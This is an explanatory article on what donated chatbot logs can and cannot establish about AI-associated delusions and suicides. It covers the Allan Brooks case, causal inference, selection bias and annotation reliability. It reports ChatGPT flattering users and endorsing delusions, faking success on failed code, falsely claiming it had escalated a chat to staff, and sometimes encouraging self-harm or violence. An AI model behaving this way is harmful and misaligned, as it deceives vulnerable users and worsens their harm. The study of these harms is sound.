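# What donated chat logs from affected users can and cannot establish about AI harms

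## What is a donated chat log, and what would it have to show to establish harm?

A donated chat log is a record of conversations with a chatbot that a user or a relative voluntarily gives to researchers. It is one form of data donation, a research method in which people export their data from a platform and hand it over with consent. Since 2025, people who believe that ChatGPT or a similar product harmed them have given these logs to universities, clinicians, reporters and courts. Most of the logs concern delusions, suicide or emotional dependence on the chatbot.

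An AI-associated delusion is a delusion that appears or worsens during chatbot use, whatever the cause. The term is more careful than "AI psychosis", which newspapers often use, because psychosis is a broad clinical state that can include hallucinations and disorganized thought, and many of the people in question had neither. *Characterizing the spiral* (Augustin, Pollak and Morrin, 2026) uses the term more narrowly, for persistent false beliefs that form through sustained exchanges with a chatbot. A delusional spiral is a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs grow while the chatbot affirms or elaborates them. Many researchers suspect that sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, flatter or elevate the user, contributes to such spirals.

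### One man's export

In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from outside Toronto, asked ChatGPT to explain pi after his eight-year-old son had asked him to watch a video about its digits. Over the next three weeks, he came to believe that he had discovered a new mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the world's payments. He later gave The New York Times a full export of his ChatGPT conversations. The reporters, whose article also ran in DT Next as *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, counted 90,000 words from Brooks and more than a million from ChatGPT, over about 300 hours. Brooks asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time.

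A user can make such an export with a few clicks in the account settings. According to OpenAI's *Exporting your ChatGPT history and data*, the download can take up to seven days to arrive. The ZIP file contains the conversations in JSON (a structured text format that programs can read), other account data, and a viewer for browsing the conversations. For university accounts, OpenAI says the export also includes files that people used in their chats and metadata about each conversation. A user with two accounts needs two exports. The export does not include chats that the user has already deleted, and people whose account belongs to a company workspace cannot export it themselves.

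Brooks's file was large, but much of the story lay outside it. He stopped believing in his discovery when he described it to another company's chatbot, Google's Gemini, which he used for work, and got the answer that its chance of being true was close to zero. His texts to his best friend, who had also become excited about the discovery, were on his phone. He was skipping meals, sleeping little and smoking more cannabis than usual. He had also been through a bitter divorce and lost a business because of it. A chat export includes facts like these only if the user typed them.

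The chat log contains no diagnosis either. Nina Vasan, a psychiatrist at Stanford, read hundreds of pages of it and saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features. The therapist Brooks began to see in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. Vasan worked from the transcript, and the therapist first met Brooks weeks after he had given up the belief, so neither examined him while he held it. Brooks told Michigan Public (2026) that he had no earlier mental health problems.

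### Five claims

People cite logs like this one in support of at least five different claims:

1. The user and the chatbot exchanged these words.
2. The same pattern recurs among affected users.
3. The chatbot contributed to this person's harm.
4. Chatbots can cause harm of this kind in general.
5. The harm occurs at a certain rate, or grows with use.

An authentic and complete export is enough to establish what was said, and is far better than anyone's memory. But it doesn't establish that what ChatGPT wrote was true. After Brooks saw through the illusion, he received replies stating that ChatGPT was escalating the conversation for review by OpenAI and had submitted "multiple critical flags". *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for years, read this and began to wonder whether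 ChatGPT had gained that ability. He had to ask the company to find out that it had not.

Showing a recurring pattern takes several logs and a consistent way of reading them. Researchers write a codebook that defines types of message, and annotators (people or language models) use it to label the messages. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, and their results describe the 19 users whose logs they studied. To treat a pattern as a sign of harm, researchers also need its base rate, meaning how often the same kind of message occurs across all chats. If ChatGPT flatters nearly everybody, finding flattery in the logs of harmed users does little to explain why they were harmed and others were not.

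The remaining claims are harder, because they concern causes and numbers.

### What would have happened otherwise

Courts and epidemiologists distinguish general causation, whether an exposure can cause a harm at all, from specific causation, whether it caused the harm in a particular person. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), a chapter in a manual on scientific evidence, describes a cause as a necessary link in a chain of events that leads to the effect. Whether a chatbot was a necessary link depends on what would have happened to the same person over the same weeks without it, or with different replies from it, and nobody can observe that counterfactual.

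The Times reporters tried to test whether another chatbot would have responded differently. They gave excerpts of the conversation, fewer than 20 messages at a time, to two other chatbots of the day, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and had each produce the next reply. At every point tested, both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had. This is some reason to think that switching products midway would not have rescued him. But the experiment covered only one reply at a time, so it doesn't show how Brooks would have answered, or what would have happened if he had put his first question about pi to a more sceptical chatbot.

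How he recovered is perhaps better evidence. He kept believing through three weeks of reassurance and stopped after one flat denial from Gemini, which looks like a crude before-and-after test of the replies. But the replies were not the only thing that had changed. He had also been writing to experts and officials who did not answer, and Michigan Public reports that their silence had already begun to make him less certain before he opened Gemini.

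Another difficulty is confounding, where a third factor drives both the chatbot use and the harm. For example, a person who cannot sleep has more time to chat and is also more vulnerable to psychosis. In Brooks's case, Vasan thought his cannabis use was significant because cannabis can cause psychosis. Brooks objected that he had smoked for decades without psychological trouble. But he smoked more during the conversation because it was stressing him, so the extra cannabis may have been part of how the chatbot caused harm rather than a competing explanation.

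Reverse causation is the possibility that the early stages of the harm cause the chatbot use. Someone entering a manic episode sleeps little and talks a great deal, and a chatbot is available at any hour. Vasan counted the long hours with ChatGPT among the signs of mania. The same 300 hours could therefore have made Brooks ill or been a symptom of an illness already under way. Timestamps help somewhat because they show whether the heavy use came before the first strange message, but they cannot show when a mania began if the user had not yet typed about it.

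Augustin and colleagues conclude that no reported case has established that chatbot use caused a delusion. They consider it an open question whether chatbots triggered the delusions, amplified them, or merely became part of a psychotic process that had already begun.

Establishing general causation requires comparing groups. In the 1950s, for example, Doll and Hill found that men who smoked 10 to 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about ten times the rate of non-smokers. Such a comparison yields an association, and investigators must still ask whether bias, confounding or chance produced it. Random assignment removes most of the worry about confounding, but researchers cannot knowingly expose people to something they suspect is harmful. Green and colleagues also caution that reasoning from groups back to one plaintiff is beyond the limits of epidemiology, although courts regularly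 do it. A single case proved beyond doubt would show that chatbots can cause harm, but proof in a single case itself tends to rely on group evidence.

Calculating a rate of harm requires a denominator, the number of people to whom the harm could have happened. The best data for estimating it is the companies' platform telemetry, the usage data they collect from all or a sample of their users and often label automatically. The claim that harm grows with use is a dose-response claim, meaning that the size or risk of the harm changes as exposure increases. For toxic substances, the National Academies' *Prologue to the Reference Guide on Exposure Science and Exposure Assessment* (2025) defines dose by the magnitude and duration of exposure. It is not obvious how to measure magnitude for a chatbot. It could be messages per day, words, or the share of replies that flatter. Brooks averaged about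 14 hours a day, a very large dose by any measure, but his case cannot show whether a smaller one would have been safer. To find that out, researchers need data on people at many levels of use, including heavy users who were not harmed.

### One cell out of four

An appeal for harmful experiences will miss heavy users who came to no harm. The recruitment page of SPIRALS, a Stanford research project, opens with the question "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" This is a sensible way to find affected users, but it is also selection on the outcome, which means choosing people for study because they have already been harmed. The result is a case series, the medical term for a description of several people with the same outcome and no comparison group.

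A two-by-two table makes the consequence visible.

| | Harmed | Not harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Heavy chatbot use** | A: donors of chat logs, and others like them who never came forward | B: unknown |
| **Little or no chatbot use** | C: unknown | D: unknown |

The risk among heavy users is A / (A + B). The risk among everyone else is C / (C + D). The relative risk is the ratio between them:

relative risk = [A / (A + B)] ÷ [C / (C + D)]

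Donated logs give a count only for A, and that count is too low because many harmed people donate nothing. Suppose a research group holds 20 logs that happen to cover every case among the heavy users of some town. The three towns below, with invented figures, would each have produced the same 20 logs.

| Town | A | B | C | D | Risk, heavy users | Risk, others | Relative risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
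| Heavy users at greater risk | 20 | 1,980 | 10 | 9,990 | 1% | 0.1% | 10 |
| No difference | 20 | 19,980 | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Heavy users at lower risk | 20 | 19,980 | 40 | 9,960 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.25 |

A researcher who has only the logs cannot tell which town she is in. Reading the logs more closely or collecting 2,000 instead of 20 would not help, because every new log goes into the same cell.

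*Distinguishing case series from cohort studies* (2012) separates the two designs by whether they allow researchers to calculate an absolute risk. Unlike a case series, a cohort study allows this in principle, even without a comparison group, because it samples people by their exposure and follows them over time. A chatbot company that followed a sample of its heavy users and counted those harmed would therefore learn A and B and could calculate the risk of harm in that group. To tell whether that risk was higher than usual, researchers would also need C and D, which a cohort study with a comparison group provides.

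The people in cell C are easy to forget. Mania, delusions and suicide existed long before chatbots. According to an article in DT Next, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users in August 2025. In a population that large, some people will fall ill in any given month whatever software they use, and some of them will be chatting when it happens. Augustin and colleagues say the number of unaffected intensive users (cell B) is unknown, so incidence cannot be estimated from the reported cases.

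### What a few cases can reveal

Medicine has nevertheless discovered serious hazards from a few cases. Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors also prescribed for morning sickness. The Australian obstetrician William McBride prescribed it liberally, and in December 1961 The Lancet printed his short letter, *Thalidomide and Congenital Abnormalities* (McBride, 1961). He reported multiple severe abnormalities in almost 20% of the babies whose mothers had taken the drug, when about 1.5% of all babies had congenital abnormalities, and asked whether other doctors had seen the same thing. In Hamburg, the paediatrician Widukind Lenz had found that 41 of 46 mothers of affected babies had taken thalidomide in early pregnancy, according to Sydney University Press. Lenz also compared how often the defect occurred among users of the drug with its expected frequency in the general population (James Lind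 Library, *Thalidomide: an unanticipated adverse effect*).

McBride's few lines supplemented the cases with a crude denominator, the women in his care who had taken the drug, and a base rate for comparison. The 20% rate he observed was roughly thirteen times the 1.5% base rate. This understates the difference, because the 1.5% covers congenital abnormalities of any kind and the 20% covers only multiple severe ones.

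It also helped that babies born without limbs were almost unheard of, so any doctor knew without counting that cell C was nearly empty. Vandenbroucke (2001), in *In Defense of Case Reports and Case Series*, calls this a "mental" control group, meaning the expectation of what normally happens that a reader brings to a striking case. The mental control group helps much less with AI-associated delusions. A man who believes he has broken the world's encryption is a somewhat surprising patient, but psychiatrists have seen grandiose and persecutory delusions throughout their careers, and patients already included radios and satellites in them decades ago.

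Vandenbroucke cites a review of 47 anecdotal reports of drug side effects, 35 of which proved clearly correct on further investigation. He also gives a counterexample. The first published patient with aplastic anaemia (bone marrow failure), reported in 1888, was pregnant, and pregnancy has been listed as a possible cause ever since. But later reports are suspiciously few given how many women have been pregnant since then, and a new case series led its investigators to question the link. He derives a rule of thumb from research on occupational disease: for a hazard to come to light spontaneously, one physician or agency must see at least four cases within a fairly short time, and the relative risk must be at least four. Smaller increases in common conditions go unnoticed unless somebody monitors for them. Neither the rule nor the 35 out of 47 applies directly to donated logs, because an online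 appeal can gather cases from anywhere and doesn't draw on a fixed set of patients.

After thalidomide, regulators began routinely collecting reports of suspected side effects. Under the British yellow card system, doctors report these before anyone has confirmed them. This is signal detection, the use of unverified reports to notice a possible hazard that then needs testing. Donated chat logs suit this purpose, and in one respect they are more detailed than a yellow card. A doctor can name the drug and perhaps the dose, whereas a chat log contains the exposure itself, word for word and in order.

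A chat log makes it possible to look for a mechanism. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who reviewed Brooks's transcript, identified an early reply after which ChatGPT's tone shifted from fairly accurate to flattering. The reporters saw that ChatGPT had first written real programs to attack encryption, then faked success when these failed. Gemini went along with the story when it joined the conversation midway but dismissed it when Brooks presented it whole in a first message. This suggests that the slow build-up matters, which anyone with access to a chatbot can test without putting users at risk. OpenAI also had reason enough to fix ChatGPT's false claims that it had escalated matters to staff, whether or not those claims made anyone ill.

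## Who donates chat logs, and who is missing?

Much of the research on AI-associated delusions relies on one support group, the Human Line Project. Etienne Brisson, a business coach from Quebec, started it in 2025 after a relative became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and was involuntarily hospitalized. The stay lasted three weeks, and Patriquin reports in *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* that the relative was still in hospital when the project began at the end of March. Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and invited the people who had posted them to fill in a form. He told Michigan Public that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week and that about ten replied, six of whom described a death or a hospitalization.

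Brisson picked the posts himself, and the people with the worst stories may have been the most willing to answer, so six out of ten may be an unusually high proportion. The group later put a form on its website that anyone could fill in. Of the 185 usable reports, 39 mentioned a hospital admission and four a suicide, so fewer than a quarter mentioned either. Ten replies are too few for a firm comparison, but I would expect the proportion to drop once people no longer needed a dramatic Reddit post to be found.

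The group has since grown to 200 members according to Michigan Public, or 300 according to Daily Sabah, and most of them had used ChatGPT. Some went through a delusional spiral themselves, and others are relatives or friends of someone who did. Allan Brooks helped found the group, and Brisson later hired him as its first employee, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*. In Futurism's *Reality Check*, Brooks says the group aims to give people a safety net and to help those still caught in a delusion get out. The moderators also put members in touch with researchers and reporters, which is how many of the logs reached universities.

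### Nineteen logs

Moore and colleagues gathered their logs between September 2025 and January 2026. They ran an online survey, advertised on a private social media site, by word of mouth and in public announcements, including one in a Bloomberg feature on chatbot delusions. The Human Line Project passed on further logs with the donors' consent, after removing names and other identifiers. Journalists referred some people whose stories they had already investigated. Their reporting confirmed the real-world events those people described, which makes these cases much better corroborated than anonymous uploads.

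The dataset contains 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. Little is known about the users, because every survey question was optional and the logs from the support group came without demographics. Moore and colleagues write that four participants, three men and one woman, gave their details, but their table lists a gender and age band for five. Either way, age and gender are unknown for about three quarters of the users.

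The researchers excluded logs in languages other than English, logs in formats that were hard to process, such as images, and logs without evidence of delusions. They mention eight logs, but it is unclear whether these were only the ones in other languages or all the exclusions. Because of the last rule, all 19 logs in the sample contain delusions, so the sample can't show how often people who feel harmed by a chatbot have them. It would leave out someone who had become miserably dependent on a chatbot but had no delusions. The rule also raises the share of messages with delusional content, because it removes the logs with the least of it.

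Some donors contributed far more than others. One person sent 121,415 messages, 31% of the total, and the two largest logs together make up nearly half. Five people gave a single conversation each, together less than 1% of the messages. A percentage of all messages therefore mostly describes a few people. Moore and colleagues avoid this in their overall rates by averaging across participants, but that gives a person who sent 125 messages the same weight as one who sent about a thousand times as many. The people who gave one conversation presumably chose the one they thought mattered most, so their logs contain no ordinary use for comparison.

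Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, interviewed nine people who said they had been through such a spiral. Many of them had also given their logs to Moore and colleagues, so the interviews help corroborate the logs but add few new cases. Participants often began with practical tasks such as creative work, then moved to emotional support, role-play or intense collaboration on a grand theory. Several came to believe the chatbot was alive. Some contacted outsiders about their discoveries or pursued patents, and some lost sleep or money. Because their use often began with ordinary tasks, a researcher recruiting people at risk would have had little reason to pick them at the start.

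### Reports from the people affected and from their families

The largest collection so far came from a form on the Human Line Project's website. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses it received between August 2025 and February 2026. These are written accounts, not transcripts, so they give the chatbot's replies only as people remember them.

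Of 237 responses, 137 were first-hand and 100 came from relatives, partners, friends and others close to the person. The researchers removed duplicates, empty responses and accounts with too little detail, which left 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand reports. The screening removed 42 first-hand reports but only ten second-hand ones, so it shifted the sample towards cases in which somebody else had noticed the problem and could describe it at length.

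Pairs of clinicians coded each report, and a third settled disagreements. They judged delusions to be clearly present in 102 of the 185 reports, or 55%. This was hard to judge from a short account, and the pairs initially agreed in only 71% of cases. Of those 102 reports, 58 involved grandiose beliefs, 35 persecutory beliefs and 47 a belief that the AI was conscious. In 50 of them, the chatbot had reportedly affirmed the person's beliefs. Across all 185 reports, 105 described isolation, 61 the breakdown of a relationship and 31 the loss of a job. The other 83 reports had no clearly present delusion, which suggests that the exclusion rule in the study of 19 logs may have removed many cases.

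First-hand and second-hand reports differed greatly on some points and hardly at all on others.

| Feature coded as present | First-hand (95 reports) | Second-hand (90 reports) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight (not recognizing that something is wrong) | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| First episode of a mental illness | 31.6% | 58.9% |
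| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Hospital admission | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Earlier psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |
| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |

Morrin and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gaps. People experiencing a delusion often cannot recognize it, so they underreport it, and families may come forward mainly about the more severe or conspicuous cases. The hospital figures are some evidence against the second explanation. If relatives were describing much sicker people, their reports should include a higher rate of hospital admission, but the rate is almost the same as in self-reports, and so is the rate of involuntary admission.

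Some of the differences come from the questionnaires. As Morrin and colleagues note beside the figures, the form for relatives had no question about earlier diagnoses, so the 8.9% counts only the relatives who mentioned one unprompted. It doesn't show that most of these people were healthy before they started using the chatbot. The same omission weakens the figure for first episodes of mental illness, since it is hard to tell whether an illness is new without asking about earlier ones. The clinicians also agreed with each other less on this item than on almost any other.

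The relatives did get direct questions about whether the person had withdrawn from others and whether the person had said the AI was conscious or alive. They also had a checklist of harms that included isolation, divorce and delusions. People tend to report more of what a form mentions, so wording may explain part of the gaps in isolation and belief in AI consciousness, to the extent that the affected people had to raise these subjects themselves. Wording cannot explain every gap, because the relatives' form had no question about insight either, and the clinicians still found a loss of insight almost three times as often in the second-hand reports.

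Users and their relatives also saw different things. A wife notices that her husband has stopped coming to dinner, but she may never have read his chats. This would explain why a fifth of the first-hand reports said the chatbot had encouraged harm and only one second-hand report did. The second-hand reports are therefore better evidence about behaviour than about the chatbot's replies. The reported ratio of about two men to one woman also comes almost entirely from second-hand reports. It may partly reflect the relatives' own gender, because their form included the question "What is your gender?"

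### Donors who were not asked about harm

To see how donors differ from other users, researchers need to know something about the people who did not donate. *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) has this information because it surveyed both groups. The researchers used Prolific, a paid-survey website, to recruit users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. Participants had to be native English speakers in the United States who had used the service for over a month and talked to at least three characters. Of 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 were eligible and 1,131 completed the survey for $4. The researchers offered another $20 for chat histories, five times the survey payment, but only 237 of the 1,131 (21%) donated theirs.

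The donors could choose which chats to share and black out anything sensitive. They still donated 464,687 messages, about 2,000 each on average. Moore and colleagues' 19 donors averaged more than 20,000 each.

Only 12% of participants named companionship as their main purpose for using Character.AI, yet 51% described their relationship with the chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner", and 93% of the chat donors had at least one companionable conversation. People who used the chatbots for companionship reported lower well-being. In the full sample, more intensive use in general was associated with higher well-being, but the analysis based on donated chats did not show this link. The donors may have differed from the other participants, or 237 donors may have been too few to detect it. The data come from a single point in time, so unhappiness could have led people to the chatbots rather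 than the other way round.

Everyone had filled in the survey, so Zhang and colleagues could compare the 237 donors with the 894 people who gave no chats. The donors had lower well-being, had used the service longer, were more often single, confided more in the chatbots and used them less intensively. (One sentence in the supplement reverses the difference in intensity, but the regression table and its caption both show less intensive use among donors.) The researchers applied a Heckman correction, which estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results to account for it. The correction cannot remove differences that the survey did not measure. It cannot be attempted at all for the 19 logs, because there is no record of who saw the appeal and ignored it.

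The same pattern appeared a year later, when members of this research group tried to survey Character.AI users a second time. In *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), only 439 of 1,182 participants came back, and most of the others had left Prolific altogether. At the start, those who returned had lower well-being and used the chatbot less intensively than those who did not return. The researchers recruited both samples in the same way, so the samples probably overlap and this is not a fully independent confirmation. Still, it suggests that this kind of research most easily loses people who use chatbots heavily and feel fine, who belong in cell B (unharmed heavy users) of the two-by-two table.

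### Who is missing from the harm collections

An appeal for people with harmful experiences has other filters as well, and their effects are harder to measure.

Insight, or recognizing the delusion as one, is probably the most important factor in who donates. One member of the support group had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI, and was still trying to free it when he read about Brooks in The New York Times. If a researcher had asked him a day earlier whether a chatbot had harmed him, he would presumably have said no. First-hand donors are therefore mostly people who have recovered at least enough to recognize their delusion, which makes delusions that end look more typical than they are. Families can report the others, and 24 of the second-hand reports described ongoing symptoms, compared with six of the first-hand ones. But a relative usually can't export the logs of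 someone who still trusts the chatbot and keeps others out of the account, so unresolved delusions are likely to be scarcer in the logs than in the written reports.

Mild cases are also missing, because a person who believed in a great discovery for a weekend, then felt foolish and went back to work, has little reason to answer an appeal about harm. Without these cases, spirals look longer and more destructive than they usually are. Shame may also keep away people who suffered more, and Brooks has spoken of his own embarrassment. Donors can leave out whatever embarrasses them most, so sexual or hostile exchanges could be more common than the logs suggest.

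People who have died cannot donate their chat logs, so researchers get these logs only if someone else can get into the account, and many will never surface. All four suicides in Morrin and colleagues' data come from second-hand reports, and one of the 19 users in the log study also died by suicide. But a death attracts journalists and lawyers, who may make public a log that would otherwise have stayed private. The share of deaths in a collection could therefore be too low or too high.

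Whether people donate their logs also depends on what they blame. Suppose two women have similar conversations with ChatGPT during a manic episode. One concludes that the chatbot made her ill, and the other blames stopping her medication. Only the first is likely to answer an appeal for logs. The collections will then contain too many cases in which the chatbot seems responsible, which is a serious problem if they are used as evidence of cause. Lawsuits may strengthen this bias. Brooks, for example, sued OpenAI in November 2025. A plaintiff has a financial interest in showing that the chatbot caused harm, and the plaintiff's lawyer may decide which parts of a log the public sees.

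Publicity makes the cases more alike. The man with the $900 computer recognized himself in Brooks's story and joined the group it mentioned. Readers of the Bloomberg feature who volunteered for research had also just read about chatbot delusions. Someone whose chatbot encouraged an eating disorder might not think of herself as part of the same phenomenon, and only two of the 185 reports mention one. ChatGPT accounts for 68% of the reports, which Morrin and colleagues think may reflect its market share, but it was also the product in the headlines. In the support group's early days, members spent a lot of time reading transcripts together and learning how language models work. This probably helped them recover, but it also gave them a shared explanation, which may have influenced their later reports and interviews. A log has a clear advantage here because its messages date from before its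 owner had heard of AI delusions.

Language and technical skill further limit who is represented. The log study covers only English, and 69% of the written reports came from North America, compared with three from Asia and one from Africa. Whether spirals take the same course in Hindi or Portuguese is unknown. Donors also need to know how to export their chats. Moore and colleagues accepted PDF and Word files, which eight of their 19 donors sent, but a person with only screenshots could not have donated. Zhang and colleagues suspect that their donors were unusually comfortable with computers, since donating required a browser extension. Less skilled users may fare better or worse with chatbots, so the direction of this bias is unclear.

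Researchers could measure some of these effects fairly easily. SPIRALS, the Stanford project, lets people describe their experience without uploading a transcript. By comparing people who upload one with those who don't, researchers could at least learn how donors differ from other people who feel harmed.

### The case for collecting quickly

Brisson has said he was shocked to find no support for families like his and essentially no research. Morrin and colleagues similarly say they analysed a dataset not designed for research because the reported harms were potentially severe and no surveillance data existed. They say the results are not evidence of prevalence or cause, and present them as preliminary signal detection, meant to alert clinicians and inform safety tests. A skewed sample is acceptable for that purpose. A doctor who learns that some patients believe their chatbot is conscious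 can start asking about chatbot use now, whatever the true rate is. Waiting would also lose evidence, since people delete their chats and forget what happened.

The dates people report may not reflect a real trend in harm. In most of the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues point out that in April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made its GPT-4o model too sycophantic, and ChatGPT gained a memory across conversations. They add that the peak may just reflect growing use. The form's timing may also have contributed, since it opened in August 2025, when newspapers were full of such stories, and people who fill in a form about harm are likely to report something recent. The same peak might have appeared even if the update had made no difference.

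The group that supplied the data also has a stake in what the results show. Brisson wants to expand into advocacy and co-authored the analysis of the 185 reports, although the researchers at King's College London did the coding independently and he declares no payment for his role. On the other side, two of the King's authors have had OpenAI funding for unrelated research, and Moore and colleagues received a gift from the company.

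Moore and colleagues say they had to look for cases through channels with limited public reach, while AI companies can see far more cases. They want the companies to give independent researchers and health authorities anonymized data on harmful events and on borderline cases, where the usage looked worrying but no one reported harm.

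## How reliably do the logs show what was said?

Moore and colleagues had 391,562 messages, too many to read closely, so they used a language model to do most of the counting. The model may mislabel what is in a donated file, and the file itself may differ from what the user saw. Mislabelling matters more for the published percentages.

### From messages to codes

The researchers developed their 28 codes (message types) from the same logs they then measured, with some inspiration from common types of clinical delusion. Eighteen codes apply to the chatbot's messages and ten to the user's. They cover sycophancy, delusional content, the relationship between user and chatbot, mental health, and harm to oneself or others. Because the codes were developed from these 19 logs, they may fit other people's conversations less well.

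For each code, the annotator (the language model) received a description with examples, the message to label and the three messages before it. It had to quote the words that supported its decision and give a score from 0 to 10, with 5 for borderline cases. To limit false alarms, the researchers chose a cut-off of 7 or 9 for each code and counted every message that scored at or above it as a match.

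Some codes are broader than their names suggest. A chatbot message counts as claiming or implying sentience if it contains "I love you" or "I wanted this to happen". The headline result that 21.2% of chatbot messages did so therefore covers endearments as well as declarations of consciousness. More than 45% of all messages showed signs of delusion, but that group of codes includes any message with metaphysical themes, such as souls or telepathy. A narrower code covers users who sincerely state an impossible or wildly implausible belief, and excludes fiction and common beliefs such as mainstream religion. It matched 15.5% of user messages. (These percentages are all averages across users.)

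One message can also count under several codes. The codebook uses one line, which credits the user with having "birthed the age of conscious emergence", as its example of both grand significance and a chatbot endorsing a delusion.

Role-play was especially hard to label. Moore and colleagues went through many rounds of revision to get the annotator to distinguish it from sincere statements, and three messages of context are often too few to tell the two apart. One user began by writing fiction with the chatbot and ended up believing that it was a sentient version of a character. In such a log, the same line can be fictional dialogue at the start and a sincere belief a month later, when the request that began the story is no longer in the context given to the annotator.

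### Checking the labels

To test the annotator, the researchers drew ten messages it had flagged and ten random messages for each code, 560 in all. Seven authors rated the messages, with three judging each one without knowing the annotator's answer. All three agreed on 413 messages. The annotator matched the majority on 436, an accuracy of 77.9%.

Accuracy makes an annotator look better than it is, because two people who tick boxes at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

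κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The human majority said yes to 191 of the 560 messages and the annotator to 299. If both had said yes that often but at random, they would have agreed on about 49% of the messages (18% both yes, 31% both no). They actually agreed on 77.9%, so κ = (0.779 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489), or about 0.57. The paper's exact figure is 0.566.

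Fleiss' kappa applies the same idea to three or more raters, using the average agreement between pairs of them. It was .613 for the human raters. The two statistics are not strictly comparable, but the human raters evidently disagreed with each other a good deal too, so many messages have no clearly right answer.

The annotator made 116 false alarms and eight misses, partly because half the sample consisted of messages it had already flagged. But among the 280 messages chosen at random, the annotator still found the coded behaviours in 49, about twice as many as the 25 in which the human majority found them. The published percentages are therefore probably too high on average.

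How much too high depends on the code.

| Code | Share of messages (average across users) | Flagged messages that people upheld | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 | .90 |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 | .89 |
| Chatbot affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 | .50 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 | .49 |
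| User expresses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 | .40 |
| Chatbot summarizes what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 | .36 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 | .25 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 | .24 |

Each row is rough because it covers only 20 messages, but the differences between the rows are large. Removing the false alarms would barely change the figure for sentience. The figure for grand significance would fall from 37.5% to about 12% if people rejected nine of every 13 flagged messages across all the logs. The three human raters also hardly agreed with each other on this code. They did not all agree that any of the 20 messages ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation. For users' delusions, the annotator raised four false alarms and missed two real cases, so the 15.5% figure could be too high or too low.

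A different annotator would probably not solve the problem. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up that replays parts of the donated conversations to other chatbots. It compares two language models as annotators on the chatbot codes. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of .562 and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 reached .509.

### The suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers read every user message that the annotator had flagged as suicidal or violent, because these messages are sensitive. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. They then calculated how often the chatbot gave certain kinds of reply within the next three messages.

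After suicidal messages, the chatbot acknowledged the user's pain in 66.2% of cases, discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. After violent messages, it validated the user's feelings in 59.6% of cases, discouraged violence in 16.7%, and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. The statistical model used for these percentages adds the equivalent of two imaginary cases to each group. Excluding those cases, the percentages correspond to about seven suicidal messages where the chatbot encouraged or facilitated self-harm, and about 28 violent messages where it encouraged or facilitated violence and 14 where it discouraged it.

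This full manual review covered the users' messages, but the annotator labeled the replies. In the validation of its codes for facilitating self-harm and facilitating violence, people upheld only three of ten flagged messages for each code. In one case, the annotator mistook a mystical passage about resurrecting the dead for encouragement of self-harm. The codes are probably more accurate here, because a reply to a real threat is more likely to be about real violence than a message picked from anywhere in the logs. Even so, the 33.3% figure is far too uncertain to report to a decimal place.

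There is good evidence that such replies did occur. For *DelusionEval*, eight researchers read candidate excerpts in which a confirmed suicidal or violent message came earlier in the conversation. They kept 28 excerpts from four users in which the chatbot facilitated violence, and 21 from five users in which it facilitated self-harm.

The small number of users is a further problem for the percentages. Only three of the 19 users sent five or more suicidal messages, and only two sent five or more violent ones. Messages from one person are not independent. They involve the same beliefs and often the same chatbot with the same memories, so a reply that goes wrong once is likely to go wrong again. Survey statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

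effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of messages per person, and ρ (rho) measures how alike one person's messages are, from 0 (no more alike than messages from different people) to 1 (identical). If the 82 violent messages came from two users, 41 each, and ρ were 0.2, the effective sample size would be 82 ÷ 9, or about nine messages. The margin of error around 33% would grow from about 10 percentage points to about 30.

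The March 2026 preprint also contains several contradictions. For example, the chatbot encouraged violence in 17% of cases according to one paragraph, but in 33.3% according to a figure caption. The 17% looks like a mistake, since it is the rate at which the chatbot discouraged violence. Moore and colleagues give 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement in their online summary, which cites the version published at the computer science conference FAccT.

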